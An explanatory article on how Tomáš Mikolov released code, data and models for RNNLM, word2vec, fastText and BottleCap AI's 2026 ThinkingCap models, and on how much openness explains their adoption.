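# Tomáš Mikolov on open release of code and models in AI research

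## Why did Mikolov begin publishing his code and data?

Tomáš Mikolov, born in 1982, is a Czech computer scientist known for neural networks that learn from text. He received his doctorate from Brno University of Technology in 2012, after research stays at Johns Hopkins University, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and Microsoft Research. He then joined Google Brain, where he led the work on word2vec, and moved in 2014 to Facebook, where he co-developed the text library fastText. In 2020 he returned to the Czech Republic to lead a research group at CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague. In 2025 he co-founded BottleCap AI, a Prague company that works on more efficient AI models. He began publishing code and data during his doctoral work on language models.

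A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. Speech recognisers and translation systems use one to choose between candidate sentences. When Mikolov started, the usual kind was the n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows the few words before it. Its weakness is that it ignores any earlier words, even when they would help. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, Mikolov (2012) gave the example "the sky above our heads is". A model that uses only the previous four words has to predict the next word without "sky".

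Researchers score language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about text it has not seen. Lower is better. For a test text of K words,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_K)^(1/K)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. Suppose a model gives the four words of a very short test text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone picking among four equally likely words.

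A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Neural language models learn these vectors as they train. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and metric that researchers use to compare methods.

AI researchers can make four parts of a result open: the method, described fully enough for a reader to rebuild it; the code; the data used for training and testing; and the weights, which are the numbers the program learned. Someone who has the code but not the data can run the program but may be unable to check the published score, and someone who has only the weights can use the model without learning how it was produced.

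### Private data and weak baselines

Mikolov gave his fullest account of the field before 2010 in an interview that BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI, published on a TU Delft site in January 2023. He said researchers normally reported results on private datasets and released no code. He wrote to several of them to ask for their data but got none. Nobody could check anyone else's numbers, so people stopped trusting them and, in his words, "the community was dead".

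He also accused some researchers of cheating. He said some compared their new model with a weak baseline, which made any improvement look large. Others tuned their settings on the test set, which is supposed to measure how well the model handles new text. A researcher who tries fifty settings and reports the one with the best test score has partly fitted the model to the test. In rare cases, he said, researchers even trained on the test set. He did not name anyone or cite a specific case.

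Mikolov had made most of this complaint a decade earlier in his thesis, where he listed private datasets, preprocessing that favoured the author's own technique, missing or badly tuned baselines, and false claims to have beaten the state of the art. He wrote that he could give several references for each fault, but gave none. The list does not include tuning or training on the test set, so that charge appears only in the interview.

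Joshua Goodman, then at Microsoft Research, also complained about poor comparisons in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001). Researchers had studied improvements separately and rarely in combination, he wrote, which left it unclear how much any of them added to the others.

The refused requests are harder to generalise from, because other groups did help when Mikolov and his co-authors set out to compare the main techniques on one dataset. *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) thanks several researchers by name for sharing results or providing free tools. A colleague at Johns Hopkins had already supplied Wall Street Journal data for an earlier paper, so sharing was happening by 2010 at the latest, at least among people who knew each other.

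### The toolkit and the Penn Treebank files

Mikolov had built a language model on a recurrent neural network. Such a network reads a text word by word and updates an internal state at each step, so in principle a word from far back can still influence the next prediction. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) reported in *Recurrent neural network based language model* that a mixture of these networks cut perplexity on newspaper text by almost half compared with a good n-gram model. Errors in a speech recognition test fell by about 18 percent.

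Mikolov says he put the code, called RNNLM, online the same year, including the part that generates text. The 2010 paper doesn't mention a download, but the 2011 comparison gives a web address for the code. The toolkit page at Brno University of Technology offered several versions of the program, worked examples, and word vectors already computed from broadcast news, for anyone who did not want to train a network. The vectors were a small, early case of releasing what a network had learned as well as its code.

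Mikolov told TU Delft that during his 2010 internship at Johns Hopkins, in the group of the speech recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek, he obtained a prepared portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text. He said the well-known benchmark came into existence when he made a few small changes to the data and posted it on his website. According to his thesis, however, many researchers had already used this portion with the same division into training and test text and the same 10,000-word vocabulary, a shared setup he called rare in the field. His contribution was to post a copy that anyone could download.

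It is a small dataset, with 930,000 words and symbols for training and 82,000 for testing. Mikolov reported these perplexities on the test portion:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| n-gram, two words of context, older smoothing | 165.2 |
| n-gram, four words of context, best smoothing | 141.2 |
| the same, plus a cache that favours recently used words | 125.7 |
| one recurrent network | 124.7 |
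| mixture of recurrent networks that keep learning during the test | 101.0 |
| all techniques combined, fixed proportions | 83.5 |
| all techniques combined, best later result | 78.8 |

A single recurrent network barely beat an n-gram model with a cache. The large gains came from mixing many networks and then adding other people's models. The best perplexity was 44 percent lower than that of the best plain n-gram model. In the interview, Mikolov remembered it as "around 70", about half the n-gram score, which slightly overstates the improvement. He also warned that perplexity makes progress look bigger than other measures do. The same improvement is 11.8 percent in bits per word.

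His charge about test sets is relevant to these numbers. In the 2011 comparison, Mikolov and colleagues chose the combined model's proportions on the evaluation set because they lacked some models' results on the development set. They said so, and argued that the development set would have given nearly the same proportions. In the thesis, Mikolov reported the same 83.5 and the same proportions to three decimals, but described them as tuned on the development set. Both descriptions can be true only if the two sets gave practically identical proportions. The effect on the score is probably slight, since the tuning fixed only about a dozen numbers. Still, readers can notice the conflict only because he published the proportions.

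Other researchers adopted the benchmark. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), an online list of published scores, includes Penn Treebank results from a 2012 paper by Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig of Microsoft into the later 2010s. It excludes methods that learn from the test text, so it omits his 78.8. His score there for a single network is 124.7. By 2014, Zaremba and colleagues had reached 78.4 with one large network of a newer design.

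### Why the code had to be public

The improvements were big enough to look like mistakes. In the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 2021 interview, *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Mikolov recalled many scientists telling him that he must have a bug in his setup. A linguist at Brno had earlier called his results fake and, by Mikolov's account, nearly got him removed from the doctoral programme.

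For a while Mikolov suspected a bug too. About 90 percent of his networks trained properly on the Penn Treebank, but on larger datasets the share fell to about 10 percent. After days of searching, he found the cause. The training procedure's corrections to the network occasionally became enormous and erased what it had learned. He capped the corrections at a fixed size, a fix he described as crude, and training became stable.

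The doubters had some reason to be suspicious, because perplexity is easy to get wrong. Mikolov wrote in his thesis that two errors are typical. The model's probabilities may not add up to 1, or the program may accidentally give the model the word it has to predict. If every probability is 25 percent too high, perplexity drops by a fifth even though the model's predictions are no better. A reader can't detect this from a table in a paper, but can check for it by rerunning the calculation with the program and the test text.

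Mikolov's main argument for openness at the time was that others should be able to check results. He wrote in his thesis that he was releasing the toolkit so that others could easily repeat the experiments, and he wanted reviewers to check results at least partly by machine. In the TU Delft interview, he said that people then emailed him believing they had finally found the bug, but none of them had. He said several big companies then began to use the toolkit.

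The emails are Mikolov's own testimony, and there is no public record of who looked for errors or how hard they looked. Later work on the same files is better evidence. When other groups write their own programs and get perplexities as low as his or lower, a hidden error in his code becomes a poor explanation for the original result. The public dataset made these comparisons possible, so it helped support his result as much as the public code did.

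Mikolov took the practice from data compression, through Matt Mahoney, author of the PAQ family of compression programs, whom he has called his most important early influence. Compression and language modelling are nearly the same task, because a program that predicts the next symbol well needs fewer bits to store it. Mahoney helped to run the Hutter Prize, a public contest in which entrants compress one fixed text as far as they can. Cheating is difficult because the program has to restore the original file exactly. If it used the next symbol to make its prediction while compressing, it would fail during decompression, when that symbol is not yet available.

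Mikolov wrote that he was following the same idea when he tried to get the best possible score on a single well-known dataset. He also included one of Mahoney's programs in his comparison. He compressed the training text alone, then the training and test text together, and converted the difference in compressed size into a perplexity. The program was not designed as a language model, but its perplexity of 131.1 was better than that of the best plain n-gram model.

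In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023), Mikolov and his co-author Herel later proposed that researchers publish the probabilities their models assign to the validation and test texts, as well as their code. Anyone could then mix a new model with the existing ones and see whether it improves the combined predictions.

### Was secrecy what held the field back?

Mikolov's strongest claim in the interview is that private data and missing code were the main reason language modelling had made so little progress for decades. The history of the field's software does not fit this well. SRILM, a toolkit for n-gram models from the research institute SRI, had been public since 1999, and Stolcke (2002) described it in *SRILM* as free for noncommercial use. In *SRILM at Sixteen*, Stolcke, Zheng and colleagues (2011) reported about 40,000 downloads and an explosion of public training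 text over the previous ten years. Mikolov built his own n-gram baselines with SRILM. Microsoft had also released its internal tools, which Nguyen, Gao and Mahajan (2007) announced in *MSRLM*.

Schwenk also published an open-source toolkit for a neural language model, in *Continuous-Space Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2010), which appeared in January of that year, months before Mikolov's conference paper. His toolkit required SRILM and other outside libraries, whereas RNNLM needed none, which may have helped RNNLM spread.

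The n-gram toolkits did not provide a practical way to train a better kind of model. Bengio's neural language model of 2001 took almost a week on 40 processors for one pass through 14 million words, and it needed ten to twenty passes. On a much smaller text, Mikolov and colleagues reported a training time of about six hours for their own model, compared with 113 days for Bengio's basic version and 26 hours for an accelerated one. Many researchers also believed that recurrent networks could not learn by the standard method at all. The gains from more sophisticated techniques tended to shrink as the amount of training text grew, so it was reasonable for companies to collect more text and keep using n-gram models.

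In *RNNLM*, the 2011 paper that presented the toolkit, Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues named heavy computation and difficult implementation as the main weaknesses of neural models, and said they were releasing the code to help overcome them, without mentioning secrecy. Even in the 2023 interview, Mikolov said at another point that the deciding factor in the rise of deep learning was that researchers worked out how to use the algorithms correctly, and called open code a further "very important" factor.

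The second account is more convincing. Closed data and code help explain why researchers distrusted each other's reported gains, and why a student with a surprising result had to let strangers inspect his program. They explain much less about why n-gram models remained dominant for so long, because the better alternatives were slow and hard to get working for most of that time.

Mikolov continued building public tests after he left Brno. At Google he co-wrote *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013), which offered a benchmark roughly a thousand times the size of the Penn Treebank files for quickly comparing new techniques. To release code, however, he now needed his employer's permission.

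## How was word2vec released, and did the release cause its success?

Mikolov worked out the core of word2vec before he joined Google. At Brno in 2006, he had trained one small network to learn word vectors and a second to predict the next word from them. At Google Brain, several colleagues were training complete language models to get the vectors. Mikolov told TU Delft that 99.9 percent of that training time went into numbers unrelated to the vectors. He said that within a few weeks, his simpler model on an ordinary desktop computer was beating an internal Google model that had taken weeks to train on many machines.

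The published figures roughly support him. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) compared several models on a test of word relationships. A conventional neural language model answered 50.8 percent of the questions correctly after 14 days of training on about 180 processor cores. Skip-gram, one of the new models, reached 53.3 percent after three days on a single processor, using longer vectors but about an eighth of the text.

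### From January to August 2013

In mid-December 2012 Yoshua Bengio, who was organising a new conference called ICLR, asked Mikolov for a paper on word analogies. Mikolov wrote it over the Christmas holidays and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2013. ICLR's reviewers rejected it for the main conference, although Mikolov recalls that about 70 percent of submissions were accepted. One reviewer objected that the model ignored word order, and another wanted more citations. ICLR accepted the paper for a workshop instead.

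Mikolov had expected at least fifty people to use the method within a year, but six months later hardly anyone had noticed it. He blames Google, which would not let him publish the code because it saw the program as a competitive advantage. Senior people told him to stop asking because he would never get approval. But he knew people even higher up in Google Brain, and they "managed to bypass the blockade". Google approved the release around August 2013. While he waited, he kept making the program shorter and faster, which is why he calls it somewhat over-optimised.

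The account of the refusal relies on Mikolov's word, and he named nobody on either side in the interview. Google announced the release on 14 August 2013 in a post titled *Learning the meaning behind words*. In it, Mikolov and his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le wrote that Google was publishing the toolkit to promote research on machine learning for language and to let other researchers develop the models further. Since Mikolov co-wrote the post, it is weak evidence of what changed his managers' minds.

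Sources differ by about two weeks on the release date. Google's download page, *word2vec*, gives 30 July 2013 as the project's creation date, and some reference works give 29 July. Google probably set up the page first and announced it later.

### What Google released

The download was a small C program under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. Google offered pretrained vectors on the same page. One file held vectors of 300 numbers each for 3 million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of Google News. Another held vectors for more than 1.4 million named entities, such as people. The page also had two sets of analogy questions for scoring vectors, with 19,544 questions about single words and 3,218 about phrases. The August announcement covers only the toolkit, and Google kept updating the page,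 so it may have added some of these files later.

Outsiders could test Google's vectors or train their own, but they could not repeat Google's training because the company did not release the news articles. For research, the page recommended public texts, including the One Billion Word Benchmark and Wikipedia text prepared with a script from Matt Mahoney's site.

### How the program learns word vectors

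The program offers two training methods. CBOW predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

In its basic form skip-gram is slow. To give one neighbour a probability, the program has to calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary, which may hold anything from 100,000 to 10 million words. A second paper, which the team posted in October 2013, contains a cheaper method called negative sampling. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the prediction with a simpler task: telling real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. It works like this:

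1. The program moves through the text and pairs each word with the words near it.
2. For each real pair, it draws a few random words from the vocabulary, between 2 and 5 for a large text and between 5 and 20 for a small one. Common words come up more often, but not in full proportion. The program raises each word's count to the power 3/4, so a word that is 16 times as common as another comes up 8 times as often.
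3. It calculates, from the current vectors, how likely each pair is to be real.
4. It adjusts the vectors slightly, to raise the probability of the real pair and lower that of the random ones.

Each word has two vectors, v for its role as the word at hand and u for its role as a neighbour. For a word w, a real neighbour c and random words n₁ to n_k, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

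log σ(u_c · v_w) + log σ(−u_n₁ · v_w) + … + log σ(−u_n_k · v_w)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

If the real pair scores 2 and two random pairs score 1 and −1, the function σ turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. The right answers are 1, 0 and 0, so the errors are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.27. The program makes corrections in proportion to the errors, so the largest correction here pushes the first random word away. At the end, the program saves the v vectors and discards the u vectors.

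In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) derived the formula step by step for readers who, like them, had found the original papers cryptic. They wrote that they "don't really know" why it produces good vectors.

The best-known demonstration completes the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?" The program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman" and finds the word closest to the result. In a toy version, each word has two numbers, one for royalty and one for femaleness. If king = (9, 1), man = (1, 1) and woman = (1, 9), the result is (9, 9), which is where "queen" would be. Real vectors have hundreds of unlabelled entries.

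Mikolov first tried this as an intern at Microsoft Research, before he joined Google. His supervisor, Geoffrey Zweig, called the idea rather silly until Mikolov showed him on the computer that the answer was "queen".

The search has to leave out the three words in the question, because otherwise the closest word is often one of them. Eli Bendersky, a programmer who rebuilt word2vec in 2025, left them in. When he entered "Berlin is to Germany as Tokyo is to what", his version returned "tokyo" first and "japan" second.

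### Where the code and the paper differ

Very common words such as "the" appear next to almost everything, so they reveal little about their neighbours. The program therefore skips many of their occurrences at random. Let f be a word's share of the text and t a threshold that the user sets. In the October paper, Mikolov and colleagues gave a rule that keeps each occurrence with probability √(t/f). The C program uses a different rule, as McCormick (2017), in *Word2Vec Tutorial Part 2*, pointed out:

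(√(f/t) + 1) × t/f

*Tomas Mikolov's "Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents" code*, a version of the program that jasonwbw (2014) posted online, has the same formula. The formula multiplies out to √(t/f) + t/f, which is t/f more than the paper's rule gives, so the code keeps more of the common words.

| Word's share of the text (f) | Threshold (t) | Kept under the paper's rule | Kept by the code |
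|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 32% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 3.2% | 3.3% |

The choice of threshold matters much more than the choice of formula. At a threshold of 0.00001, which the paper describes as typical, the two formulas nearly agree, but the default in the 2014 version is 0.001. For a word that makes up 1 percent of the text, someone following the paper would keep about 3 percent of its occurrences, while someone running that version with its default settings would keep 42 percent.

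The 2014 version also differs from the paper in the direction of prediction. In the paper the current word predicts its neighbours, but in the 2014 version each neighbour predicts the current word. This should matter little, because the program processes almost every pair in both directions as it moves through the text. Goldberg and Levy noticed in the code that the program deletes the skipped words before it forms pairs. This brings the remaining words closer together, so a word gets paired with others that were originally further away. They suggested that this may partly explain why skipping common words helps.

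A careful programmer working from the papers would still produce useful vectors, but their scores would probably differ somewhat from the published ones. The programmer could not work out why from the papers alone.

Bendersky also found that the C program still works. The official download instructions don't, but he compiled a copy of the code with a single command and got results for similar words and analogies much like the original ones. His own Python version uses the paper's rule for common words rather than the code's. He trained on a 100-megabyte text from Mahoney's site, so his results confirm that the method works but not Google's published scores, which depend on the unreleased news text.

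### A flaw in the analogy test

Other researchers adopted the word questions as a standard test. In 2017 the computational linguist Kenneth Church found that they are much easier than they look.

Each question gives three words, and the answer is a fourth. The 19,544 questions use only 905 different words, so guessing is easier than the vocabulary of 300,000 words would suggest. Each of the 905 words appears in at least two of the four positions. The words repeat because Mikolov and colleagues wrote short lists of word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs with each other, as they explained in the January paper. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions.

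This makes the answers predictable. If the third word is "Argentina", the fourth can only be "Argentinean" or "peso". Church found that the third word alone determines the answer 85 percent of the time and narrows it to one or two candidates 99.6 percent of the time. He wrote a program that deliberately cheated by using these patterns, and it scored 98.7 percent. Google's best results without cheating were a little above 70 percent.

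Word2vec did not benefit from this flaw, since it searched its whole vocabulary for each answer. The flaw matters more for later papers that ranked methods by this test alone. Church could find it because the test questions were public, but their easy availability also helped make them the standard. He also tried the Google News vectors on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and they did much worse.

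### Did open code make word2vec popular?

Mikolov told TU Delft that interest "skyrocketed" once the code was out. Evidence from the first year fits his account. On 14 February 2014, six months after the announcement, Goldberg and Levy wrote that the software had "gained a lot of traction lately". A year after the release, RARE Technologies, the company behind the Python library Gensim, recalled the "buzz" and compared methods that had appeared since, including GloVe. Gensim's developers had based their training code on the C program. Programmers also wrote versions in Java and for Spark, a system for processing large datasets.

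Citation totals come from much later, so they cannot show when interest began to grow quickly. The IEEE Signal Processing Society reported 28,000 citations for word2vec in July 2021. By December 2023, the October paper alone had more than 40,000.

The order of events is the best argument for Mikolov's view. The January paper already had the king and queen example and the fast training method. If few people noticed it until August, the example and the method were not enough without the code. But the evidence that few people noticed is Mikolov's own memory, and seven months is not long for a workshop paper to go unnoticed.

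Other things changed besides the code. Google publicly backed the project, and Mikolov says that people's interest in Google's machine learning work "helped immensely". The October paper then improved the method. Mikolov and colleagues reported 59 percent accuracy after 38 minutes of training on a billion words of news with negative sampling, compared with 47 percent after 41 minutes with the technique from the January paper. Skipping common words cut the training time from 38 minutes to 14 with no loss of accuracy.

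Earlier word vectors had also been free to download. Mikolov and colleagues tested several of them on their analogy questions in the January paper. The best set from another group scored 12.3 percent, the best from Mikolov's own RNNLM scored 24.6 percent, and skip-gram scored 53.3 percent. The comparison favours skip-gram, because his team had designed the test and some of the older vectors were trained on far less text. But the set that scored 12.3 percent was trained on 990 million words, more than skip-gram was. RNNLM was also slow to train, and its largest model had taken about eight weeks on one processor. Researchers therefore had good reasons to prefer word2vec that were unrelated to its licence.

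Church, who had no part in the release, reached a conclusion close to Mikolov's about why so many papers cite word2vec. He argued that it was simple and that anyone could download it and use it in their next paper, though it was neither the first method of its kind nor the best. In many of the papers that cite it, word2vec plays a minor part, turning text into numbers that a neural network can use. He thought the analogy result attracted people because it was promising but not fully convincing, which left students plenty to improve. His explanation is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and it treats free code and an easy method as one advantage, so it can't show how much the code contributed by itself.

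The October paper won the 2023 Test of Time Award at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that had accepted it ten years earlier. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, praised it for showing how much a program can learn from large amounts of unstructured text, but did not mention the code. Jeff Dean, a co-author of the paper, said in the award talk, which the podcast Latent Space (2024) recorded, that including source code and trained vectors "really does boost your citation count".

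In his comment on the award, which CIIRC published, Mikolov gives three reasons for word2vec's importance: its speed, the open-source release that let others reproduce the results, and the surprising analogies. Together, these explain its success more plausibly than the code alone. Without the program, people would have had to rebuild the method from papers that even specialists struggled to follow, and it would almost certainly have spread more slowly. But RNNLM was just as open, with code and vectors online, and it never spread as far.

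## How open were fastText and his company's 2026 models?

Word2vec learns a separate vector for each word, so it has no vector for words missing from its training text. This is a bigger problem in some languages than in English. Most French and Spanish verbs have more than forty forms, and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, so many forms are rare even in a large text collection. At Facebook, Mikolov worked with Piotr Bojanowski, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin on fastText, a program that can build vectors for words missing from its training text and can also sort texts into categories. Facebook AI Research released the code as open source in August 2016.

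### Building a word from its pieces

FastText builds a word's vector from the character sequences inside it. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, used the word "where" as their example. The program first marks the beginning and end of the word, then cuts out every sequence of three to six characters:

| Length | Pieces of "where" |
|---|---|
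| 3 | `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere`, `re>` |
| 4 | `<whe`, `wher`, `here`, `ere>` |
| 5 | `<wher`, `where`, `here>` |
| 6 | `<where`, `where>` |

The markers separate the whole word "her", which becomes `<her>`, from the piece `her` inside "where". The program also treats the complete marked word as a piece, which makes fifteen in all. Each piece has its own vector z, and the vector for "where" is the sum of the fifteen. For a neighbouring word c with vector u_c, the score is

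u_c · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₅)

Otherwise training works as in skip-gram. When the program corrects the vector for "where", it adjusts all fifteen pieces, which also changes the vectors of other words that contain any of those pieces.

If the training text never contained "nowhere", fastText builds a vector for it by cutting the word into 22 pieces, ten of which also occur in "where", and adding up their vectors. The result includes no vector for the complete word, but it is usually better than having no vector. To save memory, fastText assigns all the pieces to 2 million numbered slots, so unrelated pieces sometimes share a vector.

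Bojanowski and colleagues compared fastText with Google's word2vec program, training both on Wikipedia. On Czech analogy questions about grammar, accuracy rose from 52.8 percent with word2vec's skip-gram method to 77.8 percent with fastText. On questions about meaning, accuracy rose little in Czech and fell from 66.5 to 62.3 percent in German. A word's spelling indicates much more about its grammatical form than about its meaning. fastText also needs less text. On one German test of word similarity, fastText trained on 5 percent of the German Wikipedia matched human judgements better than word2vec's CBOW method trained on all of it. Training fastText took about 1.5 times as long as training skip-gram.

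### Sorting texts in seconds

The classifier is a separate part of the program. It learns from texts that already have labels, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and works like this:

1. It looks up a vector for each word in the text and, if the user wants, for each pair of adjacent words.
2. It averages these vectors into one vector for the whole text.
3. It calculates a score for each label from that average and turns the scores into probabilities.
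4. During training, it adjusts the vectors to make the correct label more probable.

The word pairs restore some information about word order. Without them, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

Scoring every label is slow when there are hundreds of thousands. FastText can instead arrange the labels in a tree, with common labels nearer the top, and make a series of two-way choices. For 312,116 labels, a balanced tree needs about 18 choices.

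*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) compares the fastText classifier with deep neural networks. The table gives the accuracy the paper lists for each method and the time for one pass through the training data. The time for VDCNN, one of the deep networks, is for its 29-layer version.

| Dataset | fastText time | VDCNN time | fastText accuracy | VDCNN accuracy |
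|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG (news topics) | 1 second | 51 minutes | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 2 seconds | 1 hour | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 5 seconds | 2 hours | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Amazon reviews (positive or negative) | 10 seconds | 7 hours | 94.6% | 95.7% |

FastText trained on the Amazon reviews in five passes, which took a little under a minute in total. It ran on an ordinary processor with 20 threads, while the networks it was compared with ran on a graphics card. The slowest of them, a large character-based network, took five days per pass on the same data. Joulin and colleagues acknowledged that newer software could make that type of network ten times faster, but a pass would still take about 12 hours.

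The test with 312,116 labels used captions and tags from an online photo collection. The best version of fastText predicted a correct tag for 46.1 percent of the photos after less than 14 minutes of training. Tagspace, a similar earlier model, reached 35.6 percent after five and a half hours.

### What Facebook published

Facebook put the fastText code on GitHub, a site for sharing programs, with a BSD licence, which allows commercial use, and a patent notice. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Facebook Additional Grant of Patent Rights Version 2* describes the notice as covering rights and obligations. In December 2018 Facebook replaced both with the simpler MIT licence, according to Facebook Research's *Releases*.

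Joulin and colleagues said they published their work so that others could build on the classifier, and Bojanowski and colleagues said they wanted to make it easier to compare future methods with theirs. Mikolov co-wrote both papers, so these are also his stated reasons, although neither paper gives his view separately. In Facebook's more general announcement, *Releasing fastText*, Grave (2016) wrote of the laboratory's commitment to sharing and its hope that others would build better tools.

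Facebook also released trained models. In May 2017 it published vectors for 294 languages and a method for shrinking models to fit on a phone, which Joulin presented on the fastText site as a way to reach more students and developers. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) released a later set of vectors trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with a program that recognises 176 languages.

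Outsiders could obtain the original Wikipedia and Common Crawl text, unlike Google's news articles. Grave and colleagues named the exact versions they used and described how they cleaned the data. They kept only long lines whose language the software identified with high confidence, and removed duplicates, which made up 37 percent of the crawl data. Repeating this would be a big job, because the crawl held about 24 terabytes of text.

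It is less clear whether fastText included the method behind the best vectors, a version of CBOW that also accounts for how far away each neighbouring word is and on which side. Grave and colleagues wrote that their skip-gram method was available in the fastText program, but did not say the same of this version. They tested vectors in only ten languages, because the others had no suitable test. Accuracy on analogy questions varied a lot. Adding Common Crawl raised it from 46.8 to 70.3 percent in Finnish, but Hindi reached only 32.1 percent.

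Facebook issued the last numbered release of fastText in April 2020 and archived the repository on 19 March 2024. People can still download the code, but Facebook no longer accepts corrections there. Later in 2024, a user reported that fastText's Python module had stopped working with a new version of NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. The MIT licence lets anyone publish a repaired copy, but someone has to volunteer to maintain it.

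### Did openness drive its adoption?

Companies were still building on fastText in 2026, ten years after its release. Amazon's cloud business offered customers a text classifier that, according to AWS's *BlazingText algorithm*, extends fastText's classifier to run on graphics cards. Openness clearly helped, because Amazon had no part in developing fastText. But it is unclear from the documentation whether Amazon's engineers reused Facebook's code, which would have depended on the licence, or wrote their own from the published method, which would not.

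Developers of large language models have used fastText to prepare training text. *CCNet* (2019) describes a system that uses a fastText classifier to sort Common Crawl by language, following the method Grave and colleagues used for their 157 languages. This is weaker evidence for the effect of openness, because CCNet also came from Facebook, whose researchers could have used fastText without a public release.

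GitHub users had starred the fastText repository 26,328 times, which is like bookmarking it, and copied it 4,790 times, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. These totals show that many people found fastText interesting or useful, but not why they chose it.

Openness can't explain why someone would choose fastText over Vowpal Wabbit, an older program that was also free and open source. Joulin and colleagues wrote that Vowpal Wabbit could run the same kind of model, but that fastText was at least two to five times as fast. Speed and the ready-made models are more likely reasons, though openness did make fastText available to outsiders like Amazon.

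### ThinkingCap

BottleCap AI, where Mikolov is chief scientific officer, takes other companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and trains them further to reason more briefly. It calls the results ThinkingCap. Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time.

The first of the company's 2026 models, released that summer, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. BottleCap AI advertises 50 percent fewer reasoning tokens on average on the model's download page, *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*. On tests unrelated to the additional training, the average reduction was 45.8 percent, and average accuracy fell from 81.5 to 80.7 percent. On held-out questions from datasets the company had used in training, the reduction was 57.7 percent and accuracy rose by one point.

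The company averages the percentage of tokens saved on each question, which can differ from the percentage saved in total. Suppose one question drops from 1,000 tokens to 200 and another from 9,000 to 8,100. The average saving is 45 percent, but the total falls by only 17 percent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the company reports a 38 percent saving, while the total in its own token counts fell by 30 percent. On a test of questions about photographs, the total fell by 69 percent, more than the reported saving of 48.5 percent.

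A second version, based on Qwen3.8-27B, followed in September under the Apache 2.0 licence. In *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model*, the Czech journalist Jan Sedlák reported an average saving of 37 percent, with individual tests ranging from 11 to 66 percent. The company then modified a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

In October 2026, BottleCap AI released a version of Google's Gemma 4. Sedlák reports in *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu* that the free version uses about 39 percent fewer tokens on average than the original, and a paid Pro version uses 62 percent fewer. A Qwen model also comes in free and paid Pro versions, with average savings of just under 39 percent and 60 percent respectively.

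The company's page for the first ThinkingCap gives enough detail to check the result but not to repeat the training. It lists the tests, the settings and the number of runs, so anyone with suitable hardware can download both models and compare them. It attributes the result to "state-of-the-art finetuning algorithms" and a selected set of problems, but doesn't name the algorithms or provide training code. It identifies some of the training datasets, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but gives neither the full list nor the proportions. Mikolov is the last of the eleven authors named on the page, which includes no statement from him about what the company should publish.

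### CAP1 and the training algorithm

BottleCap AI has been less open about technology it presents as entirely its own. Its home page in June 2026 included an announcement of CAP1, which the company calls its own foundational model. CAP1 runs Pulse, the company's iPhone app for news and public reactions to it. The announcement did not link to weights, code or a technical paper.

In a post on the same page dated 13 May 2025, about a month after the company started, BottleCap AI said it had built an algorithm that cuts the cost of training a language model by up to 50 percent. The post does not explain how the algorithm works, which method the company compared it with, or how large the test model was. The size matters because savings on a small model may shrink on a large one. Jarvis AI's *Beck a Mikolov zrychlili lokální AI* (2026) quotes Mikolov's co-founder Jaroslav Beck as saying that the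 company tests on small models.

BottleCap AI may have published CAP1 or the algorithm elsewhere, but the home page does not give outsiders enough information to check the 50 percent figure, let alone use the method. According to the post, Mikolov led the development team at the time, but the company made the announcement in its own name.

The table compares ThinkingCap with the programs Mikolov helped release earlier. The entries on ThinkingCap's code, data and method refer to the first model.

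| Release | Code | Weights | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLM (2010) | Public | Some word vectors public | Penn Treebank files public | Published in papers and his thesis |
| word2vec (2013) | Public | Pretrained vectors public | Google News text withheld, test questions public | Published in papers, with small differences from the code |
| fastText (2016) | Public | Pretrained vectors and language recogniser public | Wikipedia and Common Crawl, both public | Published in papers |
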